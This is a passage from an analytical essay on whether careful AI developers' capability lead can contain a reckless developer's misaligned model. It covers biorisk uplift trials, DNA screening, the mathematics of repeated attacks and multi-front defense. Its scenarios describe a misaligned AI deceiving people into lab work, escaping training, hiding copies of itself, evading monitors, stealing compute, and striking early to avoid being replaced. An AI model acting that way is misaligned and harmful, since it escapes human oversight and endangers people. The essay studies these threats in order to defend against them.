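The best experiment so far found that AI gave beginners little help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on tasks that stand in for making a virus. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 percent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

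The people with AI got further before failing and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The trial therefore doesn't rule out a substantial effect. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

AI helps beginners much more with work they can do on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that it raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. Models also do well on written tests of laboratory knowledge. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 percent of experts at finding faults in virology procedures. Evidently, access to such knowledge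 is not enough for people with little laboratory experience to carry out the procedures correctly.

Developers have been more worried than the laboratory trial alone would justify. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's measurements from mid-2025 suggested that models might already double or triple the chance of success in several relevant areas. Bengio and colleagues, summarizing the safety reports that developers publish with their models, write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out danger, though they had found no definitive proof of it. Bengio and colleagues also cite a survey in which only 3 percent of 375 specialized biological AI tools had any safeguards.

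All these measurements are of models now more than a year old. In August 2026, the lead writer of a RAND plan for preventing AI-enabled biological attacks said AI was advancing very fast in biology but had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026).

The trial covers only part of what Birch's model could do. Biological attacks have been very rare, partly because the few people who want to carry one out seldom have the skill, according to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* A misaligned model could have both the knowledge and the motive, and the disease couldn't infect it. It would still need laboratory equipment, materials and someone to do the physical work, which it might get by hiring or deceiving people. The results from 2025 are mildly reassuring if the helper is a beginner, but they provide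 little evidence about a skilled helper who doesn't know what the work is for.

An attacker needs materials, and defenders can try to block access to them. Many laboratories buy DNA from companies that make it to order, and these companies can screen each order by comparing it with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and checking the customer's identity. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled a test order that screening should have caught. When he wrote in January, US federal law did not require screening. Voluntary screening by most companies isn't enough, because an attacker needs only one company that doesn't screen.

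AI could make screening harder to evade, since a model may be able to judge what an unfamiliar sequence would do instead of only checking it against a list. Snyder-Beattie's team argues that recognizing a dangerous sequence should be easier than designing one. If so, screeners could keep up with Birch's model without a better one, provided every company uses the screening. The argument is plausible but untested against models much better than today's.

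Evidence on how much AI helps defenders is thinner. In *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs*, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) expect AI to improve detection, decisions and crisis response, but also to make more sophisticated weapons possible. Bengio and colleagues see using AI to detect pathogens and develop vaccines and drugs as a key part of defense. But any vaccine or drug developed with AI still has to go through the same trials and be made in the same factories.

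### What lead each view requires

If biology strongly favors offense, the contest formula gives a very long required lead. A defender who has to spend 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as the attacker could make up the difference with an AI 1,000 to 10,000 times as capable. At METR's doubling time of 3.6 months, that takes a lead of three to four years. Even this is too optimistic, because it assumes that better AI can replace money and time, and even a very well-designed vaccine still needs a factory to make it. If Alder's side relies on vaccines developed after the release, the time needed for trials and manufacturing leaves a minimum risk that no improvement in its model can remove. On this view, Alder's lead is useful mainly for preventing the attack, through screening, safeguards and stopping Birch.

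Physical barriers reduce how much better the defender's model must be, but defenders need time to put them in place. A filter catches particles regardless of which pathogen they carry, so an engineered pathogen has little advantage over an ordinary one in getting through. Once enough people have good masks and clean air, Alder's model may not need to be better than Birch's at all. If factories can make 10 million respirators a month, 50 million take five months, which is within the current lead of three to seven months. At 3 million a month, they take 17 months, which is longer than that lead. But governments can order respirators before Alder builds a dangerous model, because making them doesn't require advanced AI.

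Snyder-Beattie agrees that attacking is far cheaper than defending, but thinks that defenders who spend enough can protect most people, because a pathogen has to physically reach each of them. His team thought that a concerted effort could make respirators, protected buildings and better detection widely available by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion. He seems right that physically blocking a pathogen can protect people, but whether they would get respirators in time and wear them is much less certain. Biology still favors offense with stockpiles at their present size.

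Defenses such as stockpiles may also discourage an attack, but only if they are in place before the pathogen is released. The RAND plan treats preparedness as a form of deterrence, and Snyder-Beattie suggests that strong defenses would make biological weapons less attractive to a misaligned AI.

A lead gained after the release comes too late for most of these uses. METR's doubling time for the time horizon of the best models is about 110 days, and in the example the disease reaches everyone on day 79 if nothing slows it. Suppose Alder's model still improves enough during the outbreak to get the vaccine ready on day 91 instead of day 100. Those nine days would prevent no infections if the disease had spread unslowed. If barriers had already cut transmission by two-thirds, they would reduce the number of infections by the time the vaccine is ready from about 760,000 to 340,000.

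## Whether any lead is enough when one success is catastrophic

Respirators, clean air and faster vaccines make it less likely that any one release becomes a global disaster. They don't make it impossible, and an attacker that fails can try again. Some people therefore think that no lead would be enough. Their argument runs as follows:

1. One successful attack would be irreversible.
2. Attempts will continue without end.
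3. Each attempt has at least some fixed chance of success, however far ahead the careful developers are.
4. So catastrophe eventually becomes nearly certain, whatever the lead.

The conclusion does follow, as long as each attempt keeps that chance even after all the earlier ones have failed.

Irreversibility matters because defenders normally learn from their losses. The organizations that WannaCry hit in 2017 could install the missing fix afterwards. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, point out that a report of a successful attack can help prevent a repeat but does not undo the first harm. If the first successful attack ends civilization, defenders cannot use what they learn from it. Smaller disasters might come first and serve as warnings, but nobody can count on that.

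### How fast the risk adds up

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 0.1 percent, the chance of at least one success reaches 10 percent after about 105 attempts and 63 percent after 1,000. To hold that chance to 1 percent over 1,000 attempts, defenders have to hold the chance per attempt to about 0.001 percent. In the simple contest formula with no advantage for either side (θ and *m* both 1), this raises the required ratio of defender to attacker strength from 99 for a single attempt to about 99,500.

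The increase is less dramatic when measured in months. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the required lead rises from 24 months to 60. Each tenfold increase in the number of attempts adds about a year, so some finite lead is enough for any finite number of attempts, as long as there is no risk floor.

A floor on the chance of success matters much more when attempts repeat. A floor of 0.01 percent hardly matters in a single contest with a 1 percent limit, but over 1,000 independent attempts it gives a 9.5 percent chance of at least one success, nearly ten times the limit.

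How long 1,000 attempts would take depends on what counts as an attempt. At the price AISI reported for GPT-6.2 Astra's attacks on a simulated network, a budget of $1 million a month pays for 1,000 attacks in about five days. An attempt to cause a global catastrophe would probably need far more preparation, and there might be only a few in a decade.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

The best-known related argument is in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (somewhat harmful or mixed), but the urn may also contain a black one, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be gray because the material for a bomb is hard to make. If anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass,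 a piece of metal and a battery, many cities would probably have been destroyed.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from committing crimes, there is no reliable way to solve global problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

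The number of attempts needed to cause a catastrophe depends on how much harm each one does. Bostrom imagines that five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could make a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilization would probably last only a few more years.

Bostrom thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. A protective technology can close a vulnerability, so he wants protective technologies to arrive before the dangerous ones, or as soon after them as possible. A lead can help with this. But if destruction still has the advantage once all the relevant technology exists, the world stays vulnerable, much as it would with a risk floor that never falls.

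The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, put numbers on a similar worry. If *E* people or groups can each end civilization, and each does so with probability *P* in any year, the chance of surviving *y* years is

(1 − *P*)^(*Ey*)

and the median survival time is about 0.7/(*EP*) years. With 10,000 such people and a yearly chance of one in ten million each, the risk reaches 1 percent in 10 years and 50 percent in about 700. If the number of people grows by 2 percent a year, the 700 years shrink to about 135. Sotos counted almost 180,000 people who had each published at least five papers involving genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If all of them had the means, the median would be 39 years.

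Most of these people could not make such a weapon, and Sotos used the count only to show how many people have relevant skills. His model also assumes that the weapon always works once someone uses it. Defenses enter only by reducing *E*, so we can't use the model to estimate how much a lead would help. It does show how much the outcome depends on the number of people or systems with the means, which a lead in capability doesn't reduce by itself.

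### If the chance of success falls

A constant risk of 1 percent a year compounds to 63 percent over a century. If the risk starts at 1 percent and halves every year, the total never exceeds about 2 percent. Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) proved more generally in *The Probability of Nuclear War* that war eventually becomes certain if the yearly risk never shrinks, but that its eventual probability stays below 1 if the yearly risk shrinks by a constant factor, whatever the risk was at the start.

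The speed of the fall matters a great deal, as the table shows for risks that all start at 1 percent a year.

| How the yearly risk changes | Total over 100 years | Total over all time |
|---|---|---|
| Stays at 1% | 63% | 100% |
| Falls by a hundredth of its value each year | 47% | 63% |
| Falls by a tenth of its value each year | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Halves each year | 2% | 2% |
| 1%, then a half of 1%, a third of 1%, and so on | 5% | 100% |

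*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) states that long-term survival is possible only if the yearly risks, added up over all time, have a finite total. In the last row, the risk falls toward zero too slowly to meet this condition, so a catastrophe is eventually certain. But the total would take about 10³⁰ years to reach 50 percent, which is too far off for the catastrophe to affect any decision.

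Diminishing returns are a more practical danger. Suppose defenders cut the remaining risk by a half in the first year, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third, and so on. The risk then levels off at about 29 percent of its starting value, so a catastrophe will again happen eventually.

A growing lead could make the risk fall steadily. With one attempt a year and θ and *m* at 1, halving a small risk requires doubling the ratio of strengths. To halve the risk every year, the lead would have to grow by 3.6 months a year, so the reckless developers' AI could improve at only 70 percent of the pace of the careful developers' AI. There is no sign that the lead over open models is growing at this rate.

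If the length of the lead stays the same, the risk does too, unless progress speeds up. Progress has sped up recently, but it would have to keep accelerating for the risk to keep falling.

Defenders can also lower the risk without a growing lead, because many defenses last. A hospital that has replaced its old servers doesn't have to replace them again next month. Majumdar and Chavan examine when such repairs eventually cover everything. They assume that each unrepaired weakness has at least a chance *q* of discovery in every round of testing, that repairs work, and that later updates don't undo them. With *N* possible attacks, the chance that any remains after *t* rounds is then at most

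*N*(1 − *q*)^*t*

For 100 attacks and a 10 percent chance of discovery, this falls below 1 percent after 88 rounds.

The result changes if new attacks keep becoming possible. Majumdar and Chavan have language models in mind, where longer conversations allow tricks that short ones don't. Defenders still repair each weakness eventually, but if new ones never stop appearing, there may always be some that they haven't reached. The attacker's chance of success can still fall, since the remaining weaknesses may be rare or very hard to find. But a long record of successful repairs can't prove that the system is safe now.

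Whether a lead is enough depends heavily on whether each repair stops one attack or a whole family of attacks. Suppose there are 100 possible attacks and each round tests one at random. If every attack needs its own repair, fixing them all takes 519 rounds on average. If the attacks fall into ten families of ten and each repair covers a whole family, the average is 29 rounds.

Sotos is pessimistic about defense partly because he considers the case where every attack needs its own remedy. If biology allowed a million different attacks and each took a year to counter, the world would be exposed for a million years. This is a reasonable fear about vaccines, but it applies much less to respirators, which don't have to be redesigned for each attack.

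### Whether the dangerous period ends

The risk could also drop suddenly, for example when every country has good pathogen detection and enough respirators. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, from 2023, which deals mainly with biological risks, assumes a constant chance each year that a dangerous period ends. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) derives its figures from forecasts of major pandemics.) If the yearly risk is *p* and the chance of the period ending after each year survived is *c*, the total risk from the period is

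*p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))

With *p* at 1 percent, the total is 9.2 percent if *c* is 10 percent, and 2 percent if *c* is 50 percent. Alder's lead can help by lowering the risk during the period or by ending the period sooner.

People disagree about whether such a period will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that as societies get richer, they become willing to give up more consumption for safety, so the risk could rise at first and then fall. They acknowledge the philosopher David Thorstad's objection that people have mostly asserted that the danger is temporary without defending the claim well. In their model, the risk can fall under sensible policy if spending reduces it effectively enough, but the model doesn't show that governments will adopt such a policy.

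### If failed attackers can't try again

The argument also assumes that the attacker can keep trying, but a failed attack often exposes the attacker. The formula for a dangerous period applies here too, with *p* as the chance that an attempt succeeds and *c* as the chance that defenders catch the attacker after a failure. If *p* is 0.1 percent and defenders catch the attacker half the time, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is about 0.2 percent, even if it would otherwise keep trying forever.

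| Chance of catching the attacker after each failure | Attacker's total chance of success | Attackers needed for the combined risk to pass 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1% | 9.1% | 2 |
| 10% | 1% | 11 |
| 50% | 0.2% | 53 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 95 |

Even a small chance of catching the attacker removes most of the risk from repeated attempts. Raising that chance from 50 to 90 percent removes comparatively little more, because most of the remaining risk comes from the first attempt.

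Catching a human group means arresting its members, whereas catching Birch's model means shutting down every running copy and securing every stored one. The attempts can resume if one copy survives on a forgotten server, and if the model's weights are public, someone else can start it again the next day. The 50 percent figure is therefore much more plausible for a model that its developer kept private than for an open one.

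Catching Birch does not stop later reckless developers. If each poses a 0.2 percent risk, five are enough to reach a 1 percent limit on total risk, and 1,000 would bring the total to about 86 percent. Their number will probably grow as chips and training methods get cheaper, unless governments can stop them before they deploy anything.

Stopping them may also get harder over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) models two countries that agree to pause AI development and watch each other for cheating. The follower starts six months behind. If the leader stops and the follower keeps going, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, because it can no longer learn as much from the leader's progress. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years a cheating follower would need only 5.7 months, leaving the leader less time to detect the cheating and respond.

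In Gan's main example, the monitoring needed to deter cheating becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring delays this to 31.8 months. These figures depend on assumed costs and payoffs and are not forecasts. But the mechanism seems sound, and it applies to any attempt to stop reckless developers that leaves them free to accumulate chips.

The 63 percent chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts holds only if the attempts are independent, but they may all depend on the same flaw in the defenses. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that such a flaw exists. If it does, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, and otherwise none can succeed. The average chance per attempt is still 0.1 percent, but the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 10 percent instead of 63. Each failure is also evidence that the flaw doesn't exist, and after 500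 failures the chance that it does is below 0.1 percent.

For a given average chance of success per attempt, a shared weakness lowers the total risk. But it also makes layered protection less reliable, because the same flaw could defeat every layer. Attackers can also learn from failures, and copies of a model could share what they learn, so later attempts might be more likely to succeed.

A similar dispute arose over nuclear war. Some people called for unilateral disarmament, arguing that any constant yearly risk makes war inevitable. In the Oman Observer's *Is nuclear war inevitable?*, the political scientist Joseph Nye replied that nobody knows how the probabilities depend on one another. He also thought the record since the Second World War made a high yearly probability unlikely.

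The absence of nuclear war since 1945 can't show whether its probability is low enough. If the yearly chance had been 1 percent, the chance of getting through the 81 years to 2026 without a nuclear war would have been 44 percent. If the yearly chance had been 0.1 percent, it would have been 92 percent. The record is compatible with both, but over the next century the first means a 63 percent risk and the second less than 10 percent. Containment has a much shorter record, so years without a catastrophe will be even weaker evidence that the careful developers' lead is sufficient.

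### Attackers whom threats don't deter

Catching failed attackers reduces risk even if they don't care about punishment, because it stops them from trying again. Deterrence works only on attackers who weigh the consequences. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, an attacker gains value for as long as a break-in lasts but has to spend effort looking for a weakness. The attacker gives up if the defender's speed at finding weaknesses multiplied by its speed at repairing break-ins is high enough. A defender who repairs twice as fast can therefore find weaknesses half as fast and still deter the attacker.

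This trade-off disappears if the attacker wants an irreversible catastrophe. Repairing a hospital's network quickly makes ransom attacks less profitable, but recovery efforts don't reduce what an attacker gains from a pandemic that has already killed most people. The defender then has to make success unlikely or make an attempt take more resources.

Bostrom thinks that more than one person in a million may be willing to cause mass destruction whatever happens to them. In a world of 8.2 billion people, that would be at least 8,200 people. If each makes one attempt with a 0.1 percent chance of success, a catastrophe is almost certain, even if the police catch every one of them after the first failure. Keeping the total risk of catastrophe to 1 percent would require cutting the chance of success per attempt to about one in 800,000. With θ and *m* at 1, that requires a lead of almost six years.

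Bostrom estimates that halving the number of such people might lower this kind of risk by only 5 or 10 percent. He reasons that nobody knows within several orders of magnitude how many attackers a new technology would require. If one person is enough, it makes little difference whether 8,200 or 4,100 are willing.

These numbers apply to a technology that everyone can use. Far fewer people can train a dangerous AI, so limits on who has the necessary chips and weights could keep the number of attempts small. But once Birch releases a capable model, anyone in the apocalyptic residual could ask it for help.

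A misaligned model might respond to threats differently. If it needs to survive to achieve its goal, a high chance of being shut down after a failed attempt gives it a reason to wait for a better opportunity. It would then make fewer attempts, but each would be more likely to succeed. Defenders could mistake the period without attempts for safety.

### What "enough" means

Whether any lead is enough depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. If they will accept none, no lead is enough, because the contest formula gives the attacker some chance of success at any finite ratio of strengths. No other safety measure eliminates risk either, so a zero-risk standard rules out every option and doesn't help in choosing between them. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that American aviation rules allow up to one catastrophic failure condition in a billion flight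 hours.

Most industries instead set a limit on acceptable risk. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* looked at nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly set this limit by weighing the risk against the benefits. There is no agreed limit for AI. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found broad agreement among 166 experts surveyed in 2024 that neither companies nor governments should set such limits alone, but it remained unclear what the limits should be.

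Proposed risk limits differ enormously. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* starts from British rules for nuclear waste, which cap the most exposed people's yearly risk of serious harm at one in 100,000. It argues that a consistent policy would put the acceptable risk of killing everyone far below one in 10¹⁵ per year. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, gives an example limit of 1 percent per company per month. Three companies, each at exactly that limit for 18 months, would together create a 42 percent risk.

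The AI Futures Project knows that this limit is extremely high by the standards of aviation, but defends it by comparing it with the alternative. In its example, developing AI at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover, and its proposed rules would reduce this to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The figures are illustrative, and the risk comes partly from the leading developers' own systems. If the figures were right, the rules would clearly be worth having, but they would still leave a risk that almost nobody would accept in any other industry.

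The next table applies several of these standards to containment, assuming independent attempts, a doubling time of 3.6 months, θ and *m* equal to 1, and no risk floor. The 75 percent figure represents the risk of a bad alternative.

| Standard for the total risk | Lead for one attempt | Lead for 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | none is enough | none is enough |
| One in 10¹⁵ | 15 years | 18 years |
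| 1% | 24 months | 60 months |
| 40% | 2 months | 39 months |
| Less than 75% | no lead needed | 34 months |

The 15- and 18-year figures should not be taken literally, since even a tiny risk floor would make that standard impossible to meet. But the lower rows matter for current policy. The present lead over open models, three to seven months, would meet the 40 percent standard for a single attempt but falls far short of every standard in the table for 1,000 attempts.

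A lead that only delays a catastrophe can still be valuable. If each attempt has a 50 percent chance of success, the first success takes two attempts on average. With a seven-month lead, the chance falls to about 21 percent and the average rises to about five attempts. If attempts come once a year, the lead gives the world about three more years to build defenses or catch the attackers.

The period a risk limit covers also matters. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) considers a developer that must keep its own monthly risk near 1 percent without letting a rival overtake it. Development takes 18 months at full speed, and the developer's lead allows 12 months of delay. Without safety research, the final model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so the developer must halve the danger almost six times. If it uses all its chips for safety research, each halving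 takes about three months.

The developer can meet the 1 percent monthly risk limit in time if safety research works as well as Gan assumes, but not if it works only half as well. Even a policy that meets this limit can leave a total risk of 8 percent, so a lead that is long enough to meet the monthly limit can be too short to keep total risk below 1 percent.

A comparison of risks also has to include the harm the alternatives would do. Bostrom's general remedy for a world with many potential attackers is strong global governance and policing that can stop almost anyone who starts preparing an attack. He describes a system in which everyone wears cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output. It could also protect a dictatorship from ever losing power, and Bostrom does not say whether the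 protection would be worth that danger. Someone who thinks the danger outweighs the protection might reasonably accept a higher risk of catastrophe, and so a shorter lead, than someone who disagrees.

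## Several routes to catastrophe, and where each can be blocked

So far, we have given each domain its own required lead, but Birch's model can choose which domain to attack. If Alder's lead is long enough to protect hospital networks but not to stop a pandemic, the model can concentrate entirely on causing a pandemic. We therefore have to compare the lead with every route at once. A route is a complete sequence of steps by which a dangerous system could cause a catastrophe.

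### When one domain is enough

Otto and SammyDMartin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, propose what they call the single domain theorem, which holds that an attacker defeats the whole defense by winning in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. The theorem is an exception to the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect layers stop nearly everything because their holes rarely line up. In their example, an AI escapes from its training environment, persuades someone to copy it to a computer connected to a weapon of mass destruction, fires the weapon and threatens to do it again. Strong defenses in other domains, such as banks and power stations, would not help against this attack.

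The theorem depends almost entirely on the word "sufficient". If winning in a domain is sufficient for a takeover, then by definition an attacker that wins there can take over, but it is hard to know which domains qualify. Otto and SammyDMartin suggest hacking, persuasion, long-term planning and inventing new technology, among others, but say it is unclear how good an AI would have to be at any of them. They think making an extremely deadly pathogen might be enough.

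Hacking alone probably wouldn't keep an AI in control at present, because it still needs people or robots to keep its chips running. It would also have to succeed at persuasion or manufacturing. In the slower of the two takeovers that Otto and SammyDMartin describe, an AI first makes companies and governments depend on it, then gains control of factories, and then strikes. Defenders who fail to stop it at one stage may still stop it at a later one.

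A catastrophe can require much less than a takeover, though. A pandemic that kills billions is a catastrophe even if the AI behind it stops running a week later for lack of electricity. Some domains that are not sufficient for a takeover are therefore sufficient for the disasters Alder wants to prevent.

The theorem also treats winning as all or nothing. If the pathogen route has a 30 percent chance of success, perfect protection on every other route still leaves the total risk at 30 percent. But risks also accumulate across separate routes, as they do over repeated attempts. Five independent routes with a 1 percent chance each give a total risk of about 4.9 percent, so the total can exceed a limit that each route meets on its own.

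### Defending every front

After its 1984 bomb in Brighton failed to kill Margaret Thatcher, the IRA said that it had to be lucky only once, while its targets had to be lucky always. Clark and Konrad (2007) modeled this situation in *Asymmetric Conflict*. The defender has to hold every front, the attacker needs to win only one, and both choose how much to spend.

Kovenock, Roberson and Sheremeta (2018), in *The attack and defense of weakest-link networks*, give the solution when Tullock's rule with *m* at 1 decides each front. Let *v*_D be what holding everything is worth to the defender, *v*_A what breaking through is worth to the attacker, and *n* the number of fronts. If

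*v*_D ≥ (*n* − 1)*v*_A

the defender protects all fronts equally and outspends the attacker on each by a factor of *v*_D/*v*_A. It holds them all with probability

(*v*_D/(*v*_A + *v*_D))^*n*

If there are four fronts and the defender values success five times as much as the attacker, the defender has about a 48 percent chance of holding all four, even though it spends five times as much as the attacker on each.

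Below the threshold, defending every front takes resources worth as much, on average, as the benefit of defending, so the defender sometimes protects nothing. If the defender values success only 2.5 times as much as the attacker does, it protects nothing 17 percent of the time and holds all four fronts 26 percent of the time.

Clark and Konrad found that even an advantage at every front doesn't help the defender if there are too many fronts. In the solution above, a defensive advantage of θ has the same effect as multiplying *v*_D by θ. If both sides value success equally and θ is 9, the defender gains nothing on balance once there are ten fronts.

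The world as a whole should value avoiding a catastrophe so highly that giving up would make no sense. But thousands of separate owners control the fronts. A hospital deciding whether to replace its pumps counts mainly its own losses. When it keeps the old pumps for another year, it acts much like the defender who gives up in the model.

If the stronger side always wins each front, theory predicts that the attacker will pick at most one front at random, while the defender will cover all of them or none. Kovenock and colleagues tested this with 96 students, who attacked and defended four targets. The students mostly behaved as predicted. But when *m* was 1, theory predicted attacks on all four targets, and the students still attacked at most one more than half the time. Students' behavior is weak evidence of how a misaligned AI would act. But if Birch's model also picks one route at random,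 a series of cyberattacks doesn't mean that the next attack will be on a computer network.

### Stopping one step

Within a single route, the advantage shifts to the defender, who may need to stop only one step, as with the 32-step attack on a company network. Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, called this the intruder's dilemma. *The Kill Chain Rises from the Dead* warns that exploiting this advantage is hard in practice, and so expensive that only large organizations with big intelligence teams can afford it. A regional hospital would need someone else to do much of this work.

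A blocking point is a step at which a defender can stop a route. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, show how much additional blocking points can help in a model where the stronger side always wins each contest. A route that the defender can stop at any of *n* points adds 1/*n* to the defender's exposure. The defender's relative strength, α, is *v*_D/*v*_A divided by the total exposure. The attacker stays away with probability 1 − 1/α if α is above 1, and the defender gives up with probability 1 − α if α is below 1.

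Suppose there are five routes and the defender values success three times as much as the attacker does. With one blocking point per route, the exposure is 5 and α is 0.6, so the defender gives up 40 percent of the time. With four blocking points per route, the exposure is 1.25 and α is 2.4, so the attacker stays away 58 percent of the time. If someone then discovers a sixth route with only one blocking point, that route adds as much exposure as four of the others combined, and the attacker stays away only 25 percent of the time.

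The attacker in this model has to commit its forces without knowing which points the defender is guarding. Birch's system could instead test one point at a time and save its effort when it met resistance, so additional blocking points may help less in practice than in the model.

### The hardest route's easiest blocking point

If defenders block each route at one point, they should choose the point that requires the smallest advantage over the attacker. The route that is hardest to block then sets the overall requirement. If *r* is the ratio of strengths required at a blocking point, the overall requirement is

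*R* = max over routes (min over blocking points *r*)

The next table applies this to two routes with invented ratios, each of which keeps the risk from its route to 1 percent.

| Route | Blocking point | Required ratio | Lead, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | First access to the network | 10 | 12 months |
| Cyber | The target machine | 99 | 24 months |
| Pathogen | DNA synthesis | 5 | 8 months |
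| Pathogen | After release | 9,900 | 48 months |

Defenders need a ratio of 10 if they can block both routes early. If they can block them only at the later points, they need a ratio of 9,900, which amounts to three more years of lead.

Better defenses on one route can leave the requirement unchanged until defenses on the other route improve. If hospitals control access to their networks but nobody screens DNA orders, the requirement is still 9,900. Screening alone reduces it to 99. Once both early blocks are in place, better screening doesn't reduce the requirement, because network access is now the harder problem.

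The present lead over open models gives a ratio of only 1.8 to 3.8, which is too low even with early blocking. But if strength grows in proportion to spending, defenders could make up the difference by spending about three to six times as much as the attacker. Without early blocking, they would have to spend roughly 2,600 to 5,500 times as much.

These figures allow a 1 percent risk on each route, so the total could be almost 2 percent. To keep the total to 1 percent with *m* at 1, defenders need a ratio of about the sum of the routes' ratios, which is 15 with early blocking. If one route requires a far higher ratio than the rest, the sum is only slightly larger than that ratio, as with 9,900 and 99, which add up to 9,999. But twenty routes that each require a ratio of 10 would together require about 200, so a defense can fail even if no route is especially weak.

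A block that stops all routes at once avoids this problem. If checks on compute prevent Birch from training its model, defenders don't need separate blocks for hospitals and DNA. Stopping the training would even prevent attacks that nobody has thought of. This works only until the weights of a dangerous model are public.

### When layers multiply, and when they fail together

Defenders can also use several blocking points on the same route. At a ratio of 10 in the example, the attacker gets past access control 1 percent of the time and past the defenses at the target 9 percent of the time. If the two are independent, it gets past both only 0.09 percent of the time. The second layer helps much less on the pathogen route, because defenses after release fail 91 percent of the time at that ratio. With both layers on both routes, defenders need a ratio of about 6, instead of 15, to keep the total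 risk to 1 percent, which cuts the required lead from 14 months to 9.

Miss rates don't multiply in this way when layers share a weakness. Suppose Alder's model checks DNA orders when customers place them and again before shipping. A sequence that fools it once will probably fool it again. If each check misses 10 percent of dangerous orders, two independent checks miss 1 percent. But if one dangerous order in twenty can fool every check of this kind, two checks miss about 5.3 percent, and a third only reduces this to 5.0 percent. A different kind of check, such as a person phoning the customer's laboratory, would probably help more than a third run of the model.

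Otto and SammyDMartin illustrate layered defense with an invented logistics AI that passes its safety tests and then hides copies of itself in other companies' systems. Security software detects the unusual network traffic, a separate monitor detects unexplained computing activity, and people disconnect the AI in time. The monitors can catch what the tests missed because they check for different things. This is only a story, though, and the defense would fail if the AI acted before people had agreed on a response.

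Success on one route can also remove a block on another. A DNA company probably runs its screening software on an ordinary network. If Birch's model can break in and switch the software off, it doesn't matter how well the software recognizes dangerous sequences. Unless the company stops the model at the point of access, the early block on the pathogen route requires a ratio of 99 instead of 5. This makes the single domain theorem more worrying, because hacking could help cause a biological catastrophe even if it couldn't cause one by itself.

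### What limits early blocking

Defenders can't specifically block a route they don't know about. A 5 percent chance that Birch's model finds such a route and succeeds is part of the risk floor, so the total risk stays at 5 percent or more however well defenders block the known routes. Nobody can measure this chance, so estimates are mostly guesses.

An attack may also begin before the AI reaches the defenders' checks. In the faster takeover that Otto and SammyDMartin describe, the AI attacks from inside the laboratory during development or soon afterwards, so a check before public release comes too late. They cite the philosopher Toby Ord's point that a model that expects its developer to replace it within months may act as soon as it has any chance of winning. Such an attack is more likely to fail than one the model has prepared for years, but it also gives defenders less time to prepare.

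The law restricts defenders more than it restricts a misaligned AI. Birch's model can steal computing power and use money from hacked accounts to hire people, whereas Alder is liable for what its own model does. Otto and SammyDMartin compare legal roles for a defensive AI. One that works for a security company can protect clients but has little authority to act on anyone else's computers. One that works for the police can usually act only after a crime and only within the country. One that works for an army or a secret service can act abroad, but other countries may treat this as an act of war.

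These restrictions matter most for early blocking because many early steps are legal, such as renting computers, hiring a laboratory technician and ordering most DNA. If Birch thinks its model is working properly, Alder has no right to switch it off, and even the police may have to wait until a crime occurs. A government can change this by requiring checks before the dangerous step, such as DNA screening. It could also give defensive AI wider powers, but those powers could threaten citizens. Working within the law also helps defenders, because they can openly raise money, work with the authorities and ask the public for help.

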